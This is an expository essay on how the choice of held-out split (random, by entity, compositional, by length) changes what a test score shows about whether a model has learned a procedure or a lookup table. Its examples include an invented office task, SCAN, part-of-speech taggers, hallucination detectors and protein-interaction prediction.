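# How the choice of held-out split changes conclusions about what procedure a model has learned

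## What a held-out test can say about a learned procedure

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program without writing out the steps it follows. A programmer sets up a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm changes those numbers gradually until the model's outputs match the right answers to a set of examples. Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, can have billions of these numbers. The numbers do not look like a set of rules, so people who want to know what a model has learned usually start by testing it.

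In the standard test, an experimenter sets aside some of the available examples, trains the model on the rest, and scores it on the held-out ones. A good score shows that the model does more than repeat its training answers. People often also conclude that the model has learned how to do the task, as a child who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers that never came up in class. Whether that follows depends on which examples the experimenter held out. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks on commands in a small artificial language. The networks got nearly every command right when the test commands were chosen at random, but almost none when the test put one familiar verb into new combinations.

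An invented task makes the choices easy to count. An office has ten employees, each with one manager, one deputy, one mentor and one auditor, all of them colleagues. A question names an employee and a chain of one to three of these relations, for example "Who is the manager of the mentor of Ann?" Every question comes with a sheet listing the same forty one-step facts (Ann's mentor is Ben, Ben's manager is Cho, and so on), so the model always has the information it needs. There are 10 × 4 = 40 one-step questions, 10 × 4² = 160 two-step questions and 10 × 4³ = 640 three-step questions. Together, these 840 questions form the task's input space, the set of all inputs it allows.

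### What the score measures

Researchers usually choose held-out examples at random, which is called a random split. For the office questions, this means drawing 168 of the 840 (20 percent) for the test and training on the other 672. Any difference between the two sets in how often Ann, long chains or the word "mentor" appear is due to chance. Statisticians say that both sets come from the same distribution, which is a rule for how often each possible example turns up.

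Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a test supports. The score itself is an average over the held-out examples, which they call the empirical error:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $D_e$ is the held-out set, $x_i$ a question, $y_i$ its right answer, $f(x_i)$ the model's answer, and $\ell$ a penalty, say 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model that misses 8 of 168 questions has an empirical error of just under 5 percent. People want to know the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average penalty over unlimited new examples from the same distribution. The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test examples had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

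A held-out test result is useful, including for comparing models, but it applies only to the distribution the test examples were drawn from. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step to a larger claim as $M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$, where the measurement $M$ on a set of models $F$ yields the inference $I$ only together with extra assumptions $A$. "This model follows the chain one step at a time" is a larger claim of this kind, so the test result supports it only if such assumptions are added.

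Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that random splits were the norm in language research for decades and that scores on them climbed fast. On GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Over the same period, many studies found models that had top scores on random splits but failed when the test data differed systematically from the training data.

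### Procedures, lookup tables and rival explanations

Here, a procedure is a rule applied step by step that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind, including inputs absent from training. In the office example, the procedure is to find the line on the sheet that matches the employee's name and the relation nearest to it, replace both with the colleague on that line, and repeat until no relation remains. This works for chains of any length and for any set of facts the sheet might contain.

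A lookup table stores answers to particular inputs or parts of inputs, and it gives no answer for an input that has no entry. At one extreme, each entry answers a whole question, and the table has 840 entries if training covers every question. Entries can also cover parts of questions. A table with 160 entries could record where each pair of relations leads from each employee, and a model could combine those entries with others.

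A lookup table is one kind of rival explanation, which is any way of getting the test answers right without the procedure the experimenter has in mind. Suppose Ruth manages everyone else in the office. A model can then answer "Ruth" to every question that asks for somebody's manager, without using the rest of the chain or the sheet. It will be wrong only when the rest of the chain ends at Ruth herself.

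A widely used language task presents two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Hupkes and colleagues report that two teams showed in 2018 that models could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because words such as "not" appeared more often in contradictions. A random split puts the same pattern in the training and test sets, so the test can't expose a model that relies on it. Psychologists have had the same problem with animals. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an animal sees a pair of matching or differing items and has to choose another pair with the same relation. Animals that succeeded seemed to grasp "same" and "different" until experimenters found that some were responding to the amount of variety in the display.

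Passing a held-out test is evidence that a model learned a particular procedure only to the extent that the model would have failed if a rival explanation were true. Mayo (2026) makes a similar point about statistical hypotheses. In *Severe Testing*, she argues that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. She also warns against comparing a claim with a single weak competitor. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90 percent of swans are white" over that competitor without limit, but it does almost nothing to rule out 30 or 60 percent. Similarly, a good score on held-out questions refutes "the model stores only its training answers", but it doesn't establish that the procedure explains the score better than other rivals do.

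### Systematicity and productivity

Experimenters who test for systematicity take the idea from an older argument about the mind. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the view that thinking is the activity of networks of simple linked units. The paper compared a speaker of English with someone who has memorised an enormous phrase book. The person with the phrase book can learn any entry without learning the others, and so might know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other, a property that Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They explained it by arguing that both sentences consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that a mind which handles one must understand the parts and the arrangement. In a test, systematicity is the ability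 to use a known part correctly in any combination the rules allow.

Productivity is the ability to apply known rules to longer or deeper cases than those already seen. Someone who knows how to add, for example, knows rules that cover sums of any size, though nobody will ever work out more than a finite number of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that assuming an unbounded ability has the advantage of ruling out tricks such as "storing all the pairs that define a function", since no store is large enough. Defenders of networks replied that people are quite bad at deeply nested sentences ("The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved"), so Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case on systematicity, which doesn't require assuming unlimited abilities.

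Fodor and Pylyshyn asked about internal workings, which a behavioural test reveals only indirectly. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four sentences reproduces the language perfectly and may even be the most efficient way to store it, but it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. An account based on two names and a relation does explain this. Vegner and colleagues also distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and complain that benchmarks test the behaviour while their designers claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn.

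Whether a model has learned a list of answers or a rule is central to a theory of the mind. But someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can accept a list, as long as it covers every input. In the office example, a complete table of 840 answers and the step-by-step rule agree on every question until Ann gets a new mentor.

### Four ways to divide the same questions

A split has a unit, which the experimenter puts entirely in either the training set or the test set. In a random split, the unit is a single question. In other splits, it can be an entity (a person, object, document or graph), a combination of parts, or a length.

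| Split | What goes into the test | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 percent of all questions, by lot | 672 | 168 |
| By starting employee | every question that starts from Ann or Raj | 672 | 168 |
| Compositional | every chain with "mentor" directly followed by "auditor" | 750 | 90 |
| Length | every three-step question | 200 | 640 |

Every split except the random one is designed to break the condition that training and test questions come from the same distribution. The correct answer to each question stays the same, but the mix of questions changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. The score then becomes evidence about whether the model learned a particular rival procedure, rather than an estimate of its error on new questions from the training distribution.

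**Random split and split by employee.** Each employee starts 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 questions, so holding out two employees gives a test of 168, the same size as the random one. A model could answer some questions without using the sheet, by storing answers in a table organised by starting employee. A random split leaves about 67 of Ann's 84 questions in training. The sixteen two-step chains from Ann can end at only ten people, so several must end at the same person. If the manager of Ann's mentor and the deputy of Ann's auditor are both Cho, any further relation gives the same answer for both chains. A model that has grouped these chains can fill a gap under one from its entry under the other, and will get a fair share of the random test right this way. It fails when all 84 of Ann's questions are held out, because it has no entries under Ann to work from.

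The split by starting employee still has a leak. If Ann is Ben's mentor, the training question "Who is the manager of the mentor of Ben?" has Ann's manager as its answer. A model can learn facts about Ann from such questions and still ignore the sheet. Ann may also appear as an answer, which teaches the model where that name tends to fit. A strict entity-disjoint split, in which the people in the test never occur in training, therefore has to remove every training question that starts from, passes through or ends at Ann or Raj, as well as their lines on the training sheets. If the facts are random, each step from another employee has a 7 in 9 chance of avoiding both, and only about half of the 672 training questions remain.

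**New combinations.** In a compositional split, every part of a test input occurred in training, but the combination did not. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (van Zee, 2020) describes the ideal as a test with the same atoms, or building blocks, in similar proportions, but different compounds. Holding out "the mentor of the auditor of" comes fairly close. That pair appears in one two-step chain and eight three-step chains, four with an extra relation before it and four with one after it. With ten employees, these nine chains give 90 held-out questions, and the word "mentor" still occurs 460 times in the training questions.

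This split is designed to test for the rival procedure, the table of relation pairs. Under a random split, two-step training questions directly fill about 128 of the table's 160 entries. Under the compositional split, the ten entries for "mentor of the auditor" stay empty, so the table can't answer the ten two-step test questions. The eighty three-step questions are weaker evidence because a model can sometimes divide the chain elsewhere. To find the manager of the mentor of Ann's auditor, for example, it can look up Ann's auditor and then use its stored entry for the manager of that person's mentor. It is therefore better to report the two groups separately. Neither group provides evidence against a model that has stored the forty one-step facts, since all of them are among the training questions.

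Vegner and colleagues use a scale from Hadley (1994), who called a learner weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words in positions where those words have already appeared, and strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions that are new for them. "Mentor" and "auditor" have appeared in every position, so the 90 questions test only for weak systematicity. For a harder test, the experimenter could limit "auditor" to one-step questions in training, then test the model on the 440 longer questions that contain it.

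A model can also pass on a few chosen combinations and fail on many others. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network is given a few example phrases in an invented language, in which words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. It then interprets a new phrase containing a colour word that the examples show only in isolation. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the examples but tested the network on 100 other phrases. It got 51 of them right whichever words stood for which colours, and 25 wrong every time. It could learn an operation that repeats a disc two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one that repeats it once or nine times. This was a small network built for one task, so the result doesn't transfer to the large models of 2026. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*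 (2025) likewise argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity.

**Longer chains.** Training on one- and two-step questions and testing on three-step questions is a length split, which tests productivity. It rules out a model that has learned to read one fact, then another, and then stop. With 640 questions, it is by far the largest of the four tests, but a model can answer all of them without consulting the sheet if it has memorized the 200 training answers, which cover every individual fact and every two-step chain. It looks up the two-step part of the question, then one more relation. Joining two stored answers could extend this method to four steps, but it would fail at five.

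None of the four splits in the table can rule out a model that has stored the forty facts and chains them correctly to any length. Such a model has learned a procedure if the stated inputs are questions about this office, but not if they are questions about whatever office the sheet describes. Only a test on a sheet with different facts can show whether the model has learned the more general procedure. An exhaustive test, which runs the model on every possible input, would be easy with 840 questions but would not help, because they all concern the same office.

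### When the model fails

A failed test also has more than one possible explanation, since a model may have learned the procedure and still fail. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people do better with difficult sentences when they have more time, or pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lay in memory and attention rather than in their knowledge of the language. Vegner and colleagues give the example of small children, who may know that a hidden object still exists but not show it because they are distracted or don't care. Similarly, a system with several parts may fail because a later part corrupts correct information from an earlier one.

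Vegner and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that comes close to this. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, on a task that requires recombining a set of hidden variables. The experimenters could decode the variables from the network's internal activity, but the network did not use them on combinations outside its training range, and it failed on those combinations. It succeeded once the experimenters added a component that took the variables explicitly as input. From the test score alone, they could not have distinguished the original network from one that had never inferred the variables.

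The strict entity-disjoint split of the office can cause a model to fail for reasons unrelated to chaining. A network represents each word by a list of numbers that training adjusts. If Ann's name never occurs in training, the list for her name keeps its random starting values. The model may then miss "Who is the manager of the mentor of Ann?" because it cannot find Ann on the sheet, even if it follows chains well. If it also misses the eight one-step questions about Ann and Raj, the problem is with the names or with reading the sheet, and its answers to the longer questions are not evidence for or against chaining.

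## Random splits compared with splits by entity

Besides estimating a model's error rate on further examples from the same source, a random split can sometimes put a firm upper limit on it. Suppose a model answers 3,000 test questions without a mistake, and the questions are independent draws from the questions that people will put to it in use. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of 3,000 right answers in a row is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

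$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

If a model gets all 3,000 questions right, the experimenter can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the limit after $n$ trials without a failure is $3/n$. This limit does not depend on how the model gets its answers, so it is the same for a lookup table and a step-by-step rule.

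The limit applies to an average over a particular mix of questions. Suppose 1 in 2,000 questions in an office concerns a recent hire, and the model gets all of those wrong. Its error rate is 0.05 percent, and a random test of 3,000 questions has a 22 percent chance of including none about a recent hire. If the office then hires many people, and a tenth of all questions are about them, the model fails 10 percent of the time. That is a hundred times the limit, although the model is the same and the calculation was correct. In general, if no kind of question becomes more than $k$ times as common as before, the error rate can't exceed $k$ times the old limit. Here $k$ is 200, which allows an error rate of up to 20 percent. For questions about a person who never occurred in the source, no value of $k$ is large enough, so the limit gives no bound.

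The unit that the experimenter samples also matters. If the 3,000 questions come from 300 randomly chosen people with ten questions each, and the model tends to get all of a person's questions right or all of them wrong, the test has closer to 300 independent trials than 3,000. The limit is then about 1 percent. An entity-disjoint split with randomly chosen people is still a random split, but of people rather than questions. It supports a claim about other people from the same source, and the strength of that claim depends on how many people are in the test.

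### Standard, random and adversarial splits

Language researchers have argued about random splits for a different reason. For many tasks they share one fixed division of the data, called the standard split, so that scores are comparable. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, suspected that developers had unwittingly fitted their systems to the quirks of one such split. They retrained six part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, on twenty random splits of the *Wall Street Journal* articles long used in the field.

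Most of the published ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger's advantage over a rival, LAPOS, did not. The advantage was significant on the standard split but on only one of the twenty random splits. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it was never significant, and the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS in fourteen of twenty splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that researchers should compare systems on several random splits.

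They also noticed that scores were slightly higher on the random splits, and suggested a reason. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and once in the test set. A random split assigns sentences one by one, so it would probably put some of that article's sentences in the training set and others in the test set. The tagger could then train on an article's unusual words and be tested on the same article. This is a small case of entity leakage, in which an entity (here an article) contributes examples to both training and test sets, and something specific to it helps the model on the test.

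Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are also too optimistic. On seven language tasks, they compared several kinds of split with new samples of text that a user would expect the system to handle. For the tagger, the new sample was text from the news agency Xinhua. For a system that predicts emojis, it was tweets from the day after the training data ended. They measured how much of a guessing baseline's error each system removed, and random splits overestimated this on all seven tasks. One system used the internal activity of the language model BERT to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It removed about 80 percent of the baseline's error on random splits but only 45 percent on new samples.

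Deliberately difficult splits came closer on average to performance on new samples, but they did not reliably give a lower bound on it. Søgaard and colleagues tried a split that put the longest sentences in the test set, and an adversarial split that made the training and test sets as different as possible by a statistical measure of distance. The long-sentence split still overestimated performance on new samples for five of the seven tasks, and the adversarial split did so for four. For news classification, the system even did better on the long sentences than on a random split.

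The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to repair the comparison of taggers on *Wall Street Journal* text. Repeated random splits can show whether one tagger beats another on that text, but not whether the same ranking will hold elsewhere. When Søgaard and colleagues removed a component from their tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

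Text from a new source is a good test of how a system will do in use, but it doesn't show clearly what the system has learned. Xinhua differs from the *Wall Street Journal* in vocabulary, subjects and house style, so a lower score on Xinhua could have many causes. A random split and an entity split of the same dataset differ much less, so a gap between their scores has fewer possible causes.

### The same data, split both ways

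A hallucination detector is a program that predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested several on ScientistQA, a set of questions that describe a scientist and ask which of two candidates fits. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Many of the questions are about the same scientists, so a random split puts questions about one person in both the training and test sets.

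One of the detectors is a probe, a small network that reads Llama's internal activity at the end of its answer. Another works mainly by altering the question. It blanks out two words at a time, records how far Llama's preference between the two candidates moves, deletes the most influential words, and repeats this on the remaining words. Tong and colleagues scored both detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores .5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

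| Detector | Questions split at random | Scientists kept apart | Trained on scientists, tested on athletes, musicians and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal activity | .904 | .765 | .677 |
| Blanking out words | .917 | .908 | .931 |

These scores are for questions where a separate check had shown that Llama knew the relevant facts. On the random split, the detectors look about equally good, and a buyer would probably choose the probe because it is far cheaper to run. When no scientist appears in both the training and held-out sets, the probe is 14 points behind. A plausible explanation is that the probe learned to recognise individual scientists. If Llama gets most questions about an obscure chemist wrong, a detector that recognises questions about that chemist will do well on the held-out ones without having found any general sign of error.

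Tong and colleagues caution that a second part of the protocol also differed. For the entity-disjoint scores, they divided the scientists into five groups and tested each group with a detector trained on the other four. The random-split scores come from single held-out sets. Scores from five separately trained detectors may not be on quite the same scale, which could lower a ranking that combines them. However, the change of protocol applied to both detectors, and the one that blanks out words lost only about a point. The results on athletes, musicians and buildings fit the same explanation, though those questions differ from ScientistQA in other ways too. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the paper gives .730 in its text and .765 in its table.

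The shared entity can also be in the answers, where it is easier to miss. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, built an agent that rewrites database code from Oracle's dialect into PostgreSQL's. Its language model stayed fixed, but the agent stored its earlier attempts and could consult them on new tasks. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the agent's output matched a reference example on the same topic from the PostgreSQL documentation.

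At first the agent seemed to learn. On 367 held-out tasks, memory raised the score by an average of 0.015 (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.025), and the score rose as the agent worked through more training tasks. Replacing the memory with random or unrelated entries lowered the score, so the memory's content evidently mattered. The team had also tested for leakage and found none.

Those tests looked for Oracle code that appeared in both the training and held-out tasks. But the 1,833 pairs of Oracle code and reference contained only 664 different references, and 264 of the 367 held-out tasks (72 percent) shared a reference with a training task. On the other 103 tasks, the benefit of memory was 0.002 (interval −0.008 to 0.011). The three tasks that gained most all had the same reference, and for each the agent had retrieved a stored attempt at a training task with that same reference.

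Grynets and colleagues then wrote a program without a language model that finds the training task whose Oracle code is most similar and copies that task's reference. It scored 0.222, while the best version of the agent reached 0.163. On a new split that kept all tasks with the same reference on the same side, the program's score fell to 0.119 and its exact matches fell from 47 to zero. Running such a program is a useful check for any held-out test because it measures how much a lookup table can score.

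The team also reran the agent on the new split. Memory gave a benefit of 0.005 when averaged over groups of tasks with the same reference, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.017. This is weak evidence against learning, because the rerun could reliably detect only effects of 0.018 or more, and the original effect was 0.015. The 103 tasks without shared references are better evidence, because their interval excludes an effect of 0.015. The rerun also shows why the choice of unit matters for averaging results as well as for splitting tasks. The gain from memory was 0.029 when averaged over single tasks, but 88 percent of it came from 42 tasks that all had the same reference.

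*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of test to study when language models learn facts, rather than procedures. GPT-4o invented 100 events and wrote about each one in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. The researchers mixed these documents into ordinary web text and trained existing models on the mixture. In the document split, they held out one document in each style for every event, so the models had read about each event in other documents. In the event split, they held out all the documents for a third of the events.

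All the models became better at predicting the held-out documents with both splits, and slightly more so with the document split. Accuracy also rose on multiple-choice questions about the training events, as expected if the models had learned the facts. More surprisingly, it rose almost as much on questions about the held-out events, which were invented, so the models could not have worked out what happened in them without reading about them. The models may have learned what the answers to such questions tend to look like, or GPT-4o may have reused details from one event in another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that they could not separate learning facts from learning style.

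Here, the held-out events act as a control group. With the document split alone, the whole rise in accuracy would look like knowledge of the events. The event split shows that most of that rise would have occurred anyway, so only the small difference between the two sets of questions could be evidence of learned facts.

### Pairs of entities

Keeping entities apart is harder when each example contains more than one. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes a project on live music recordings in which each row of data was a pair of performances. No row occurred in both training and test, but performance A could be in the training pair (A, B) and again in the held-out pair (A, C). He argues that the right unit to split by depends on the claim. Keeping copies of one recording on the same side of the split isn't enough to show that a program recognises a song, because songs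 from the same concert share a room, a crowd and a sound mix, and the program may be recognising those instead.

Biologists have the same problem when they predict whether two proteins interact. In 2012, Yungki Park and Edward Marcotte proposed sorting the test pairs into three classes: C1, where both proteins occur in training pairs, C2, where only one does, and C3, where neither does. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports one method's AUROC scores on their yeast data. The table shows these scores beside an invented example in which an experimenter holds out 20 of 100 proteins, which form 4,950 possible pairs.

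| Class | Proteins in the test pair | Pairs in the invented example | AUROC on yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | both in training | 3,160 (shared between training and test) | .82 |
| C2 | one new | 1,600 | .62 |
| C3 | both new | 190 | .61 |

Ordinary cross-validation, which assigns pairs at random, also gave .82, because nearly all of its test pairs are in class C1. If a protein occurs in ten pairs and each pair has a 20 percent chance of going into the test set, the chance that a test pair's protein is absent from training is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. *SPRINT*, a comparison of five methods on Park and Marcotte's data, also found that results were similar for random pairs and C1, worse for C2 and worse still for C3. The ranking of the methods changed too. Two that were near the top on familiar proteins ranked lower on new ones, and another moved up to second place.

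*Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) identifies a shortcut that works on familiar entities. Some drugs appear in the data almost only in pairs that interact, and others almost only in pairs that do not. A model can learn each drug's share of positive pairs, which the paper calls its degree ratio, and use it to predict an interaction without considering the protein. Ahmadian and colleagues built baselines that use only these ratios. On conventional tests they did about as well as the leading models, even when they used only the proteins' ratios and no information about the drugs. This is the same kind of shortcut as recognising a chemist about whom Llama is usually wrong.

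The obvious remedy, testing only on pairs in which both members are new, uses up data quickly. In the invented example, only 190 of the 4,950 pairs qualify, and the experimenter must set aside the 1,600 mixed ones. With triples, such as two drugs and a type of cell, the loss is greater. If 20 percent of the entities in each position are new, just 0.8 percent of triples consist entirely of new entities, and 48 percent are mixed. Some methods also work by following links from the training data, so they have no basis for a prediction when a test pair has no connection to it. Even strict separation can leak information, because a new protein may closely resemble one in training, and a model can then base its prediction on the training protein's share of positive pairs.

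Ahmadian and colleagues therefore keep familiar entities in the test, but choose the pairs so that each entity has about as many negative pairs as positive ones, which makes the degree ratio useless. The baselines fell close to chance, and a leading model for predicting drug targets fell most of the way to the same level. The balanced test is the better choice for checking whether a model relies on this shortcut, because the entities are familiar and their novelty can't explain a low score. It doesn't rule out that the model uses other stored information about an entity.

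A similar distinction exists for knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Ann's mentor is Ben", with entities as points and relations as labelled links. The task is to predict missing links. In the transductive version, the test links connect entities from the training graph, so a model can store information about each entity in a separate learned list of numbers. In the inductive version, the test graph contains new entities connected by the same kinds of relation. The stored lists don't help with these entities, so the model has to work from the links.

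Sometimes a model's design shows, without a split, whether it uses relations or stored facts about entities. The network in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) gives each entity a list of probabilities for how it might be related to the entity that the question starts from. Initially, the starting entity is marked as identical to itself, and every other entity has the same list, $(1/n,\dots,1/n)$, meaning nothing is yet known about it. The network then updates the lists by following links and combining relations. For example, the brother of a father is an uncle, whoever the people are. The network cannot store facts about a named individual, so even a good score on familiar entities would be evidence that it uses the relations. On inductive tests, it does about as well as models designed for them.

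### Limits of a split by entity

A new entity has to come with enough information for a competent solver to handle it, as a new protein does with its amino acid sequence and a new graph does with its links. The held-out events in *FictionalQA* came with no information, so failure was the correct result there. We learn little about a model's procedure when it fails on an untrained symbol that comes with no other information, such as Ann's name in the strict split of the office.

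The experimenter can often avoid the problem by training on sheets from many offices and testing on a new sheet with the same names but different facts. The model then has plenty of practice with every name, but anything it has stored about Ann is wrong for the new sheet.

A language model is pretrained on a large part of the web before an experimenter fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a particular task. A word or person that is absent from the fine-tuning examples may therefore have occurred thousands of times in pretraining. In *Uncontrolled lexical exposure leads to overestimation of compositional generalization in pretrained models* (2022), Kim, Linzen and Smolensky argued that this earlier exposure inflates scores on tests that depend on limiting where a word occurs in training. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended their experiment by replacing the crucial words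 with ones that the models had not seen in pretraining. The scores of pretrained models dropped sharply, while those of models without pretraining did not.

The drop fits Kim, Linzen and Smolensky's explanation, but it could have another cause. To a model without pretraining, every word is equally unfamiliar at the start, so swapping one for another makes no difference. A pretrained model already knows most words well, so an unfamiliar one may lower its score for reasons unrelated to the rule being tested. The old scores may therefore be too high and the new ones too low. A reasonable compromise is to describe invented events in ordinary vocabulary, as *FictionalQA* does, so that only the facts are unfamiliar.

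Splitting ScientistQA by scientist makes the test scientists new to the detector, but many of them appeared in Llama's pretraining data. The split tests whether the detector can recognise errors about people it wasn't trained on, but doesn't show how it would do with people absent from Llama's pretraining data. On the full set of questions, which includes facts that Llama lacks, the detector that blanks out words scored .794 with this split, down from .908.

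Success on new entities shows that a model doesn't depend on the entities' identities, but it could still be using a shortcut that doesn't depend on them either. If every office sheet starts with a director who manages nearly everyone, a model can answer every question about a manager with the first name on the sheet and do as well in a new office as in the old ones. A split by entity also doesn't test whether a model can handle problems with more steps. A network can transfer to new maps and still fail on longer routes.

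## SCAN: a known word in new combinations

SCAN is a set of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2017. It suits compositional splits because a short grammar generates every command and fixed rules determine each command's one right answer. The commands use 13 English words, and the answers are sequences built from six actions: WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

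In the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, so the first phrase becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Walk thrice" becomes WALK WALK WALK, and "and" keeps the two sequences in the order of the phrases. In "run around right after look left", "around right" means turning right and then acting, four times, so the first phrase becomes RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN. "After" reverses the order, so the actions for "look left", LTURN LOOK, come first.

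The grammar has no recursion, meaning that no rule can apply again inside its own result, so the commands can be counted. A phrase without "and" or "after" starts from one of 4 bare verbs or one of 10 directed actions, such as "jump left" or "turn right". Each directed action also has an "opposite" and an "around" version, which makes 4 + 3 × 10 = 34. All 34 can occur once, "twice" or "thrice", giving 102 phrases. A command is one phrase, or two joined by "and" or "after":

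$$102+2\times 102^2=20{,}910$$

The input space is therefore finite. A lookup table with 102 entries, plus the two joining rules, would get every command right.

### The random split

Lake and Baroni first trained recurrent networks on a random 80 percent of the commands and tested them on the rest. One network reads a command word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, from which a second network produces the actions one at a time. An answer counted as right only if the whole sequence of actions was right. The best of 180 network designs scored 99.8 percent.

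They then retrained one design on smaller random samples. Trained on 1 percent of the commands, it got about 5 percent of the others right. That rose to about 54 percent when it trained on 2 percent of the commands, and about 93 percent when it trained on 4 percent. Four percent is only about 840 commands, so the network can't have been relying on stored answers to whole commands.

The model could still have been relying on stored phrases. A 2 percent sample has about 418 commands, nearly all of them pairs of phrases, so each of the 102 phrases appears about eight times. Lake and Baroni found that every phrase in the test commands had also occurred in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the sample even includes every phrase in both first and second position. That is nearly right, since we would expect only about three of the 204 combinations of phrase and position to be missing by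 chance. Vegner and colleagues conclude that the random split tests only weak systematicity.

At 1 percent, only one phrase in the test was missing from training, yet the network got almost everything wrong, so exposure to the phrases was evidently not enough. Phrases rarely appear on their own in training, so the network has to infer from the pairs which actions belong to which phrase, and four appearances were too few for that. The coverage series mostly measures how much training on familiar phrases the network needs before it can combine them reliably.

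Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, pointed out that a network could succeed even more simply, by moving a pointer along the command and translating piece by piece, without keeping track of the actions already produced. They removed the connection that feeds a recurrent network its own previous output, and it still scored 100 percent on SCAN's random split. On the reverse task, turning actions back into a command, it scored 51 percent, while the intact network scored 99.8 percent. The pointer method gives the right answer to every SCAN command, so a high score on SCAN is poor evidence that a network could do a task like translation, where each output word depends on the words before it.

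### "Jump" and "turn left"

For the withheld-verb split, Lake and Baroni trained on every command without "jump", plus the one-word command "jump". They tested on the other 7,706 commands that contain it, such as "jump twice" or "run left after jump". They repeated the one-word command until it made up about a tenth of training, so the network trained on it often. The best network design got 1.2 percent of the test commands right.

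They ran the same experiment with "turn left", which the networks saw only on its own in training and then had to combine with something else in the test commands. This time the best design got 90.3 percent. The two splits have the same form, but a researcher who had tried only this one would have drawn a very different conclusion about the same networks than one who had tried only the other.

Part of the difference comes from how much each split withholds. The "turn left" test has 1,208 commands according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a programming library, which is possible only if "turn around left" and "turn opposite left" stay in training. The table of 102 phrases then lacks two entries, "turn left twice" and "turn left thrice", and a model using it with the joining rules could answer 398 of the test commands, or 33 percent. In the "jump" split, the table lacks 20 entries,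 and the model could answer 326 commands such as "jump and run", or 4 percent of the test.

The networks did worse than this table on "jump". In a typical run, the design that did best overall got only two of the 7,706 commands right, both of the form "jump and run". So the network generally failed even when it only had to put a jump next to another action, without "twice" or "around".

Lake and Baroni explain the difference by the actions the network produces in training. A network that never trains on "turn left twice" still produces LTURN for "walk left", "jump left" and many other commands, and so learns how this action fits into a sequence. When "jump" is the held-out word, the network produces JUMP only as a complete answer. The network's internal vectors for the commands fit this account. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, "run" had a similarity of .73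 to "look", but the closest command to "jump" scored only .15.

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested the explanation with a control. They kept the "jump" split but changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK in both training and test. The word was as rare in training as before, but its action now occurred in many different sequences. A transformer, which scores close to zero on the ordinary split, got nearly everything right, so the rarity of the word can't have been the main problem.

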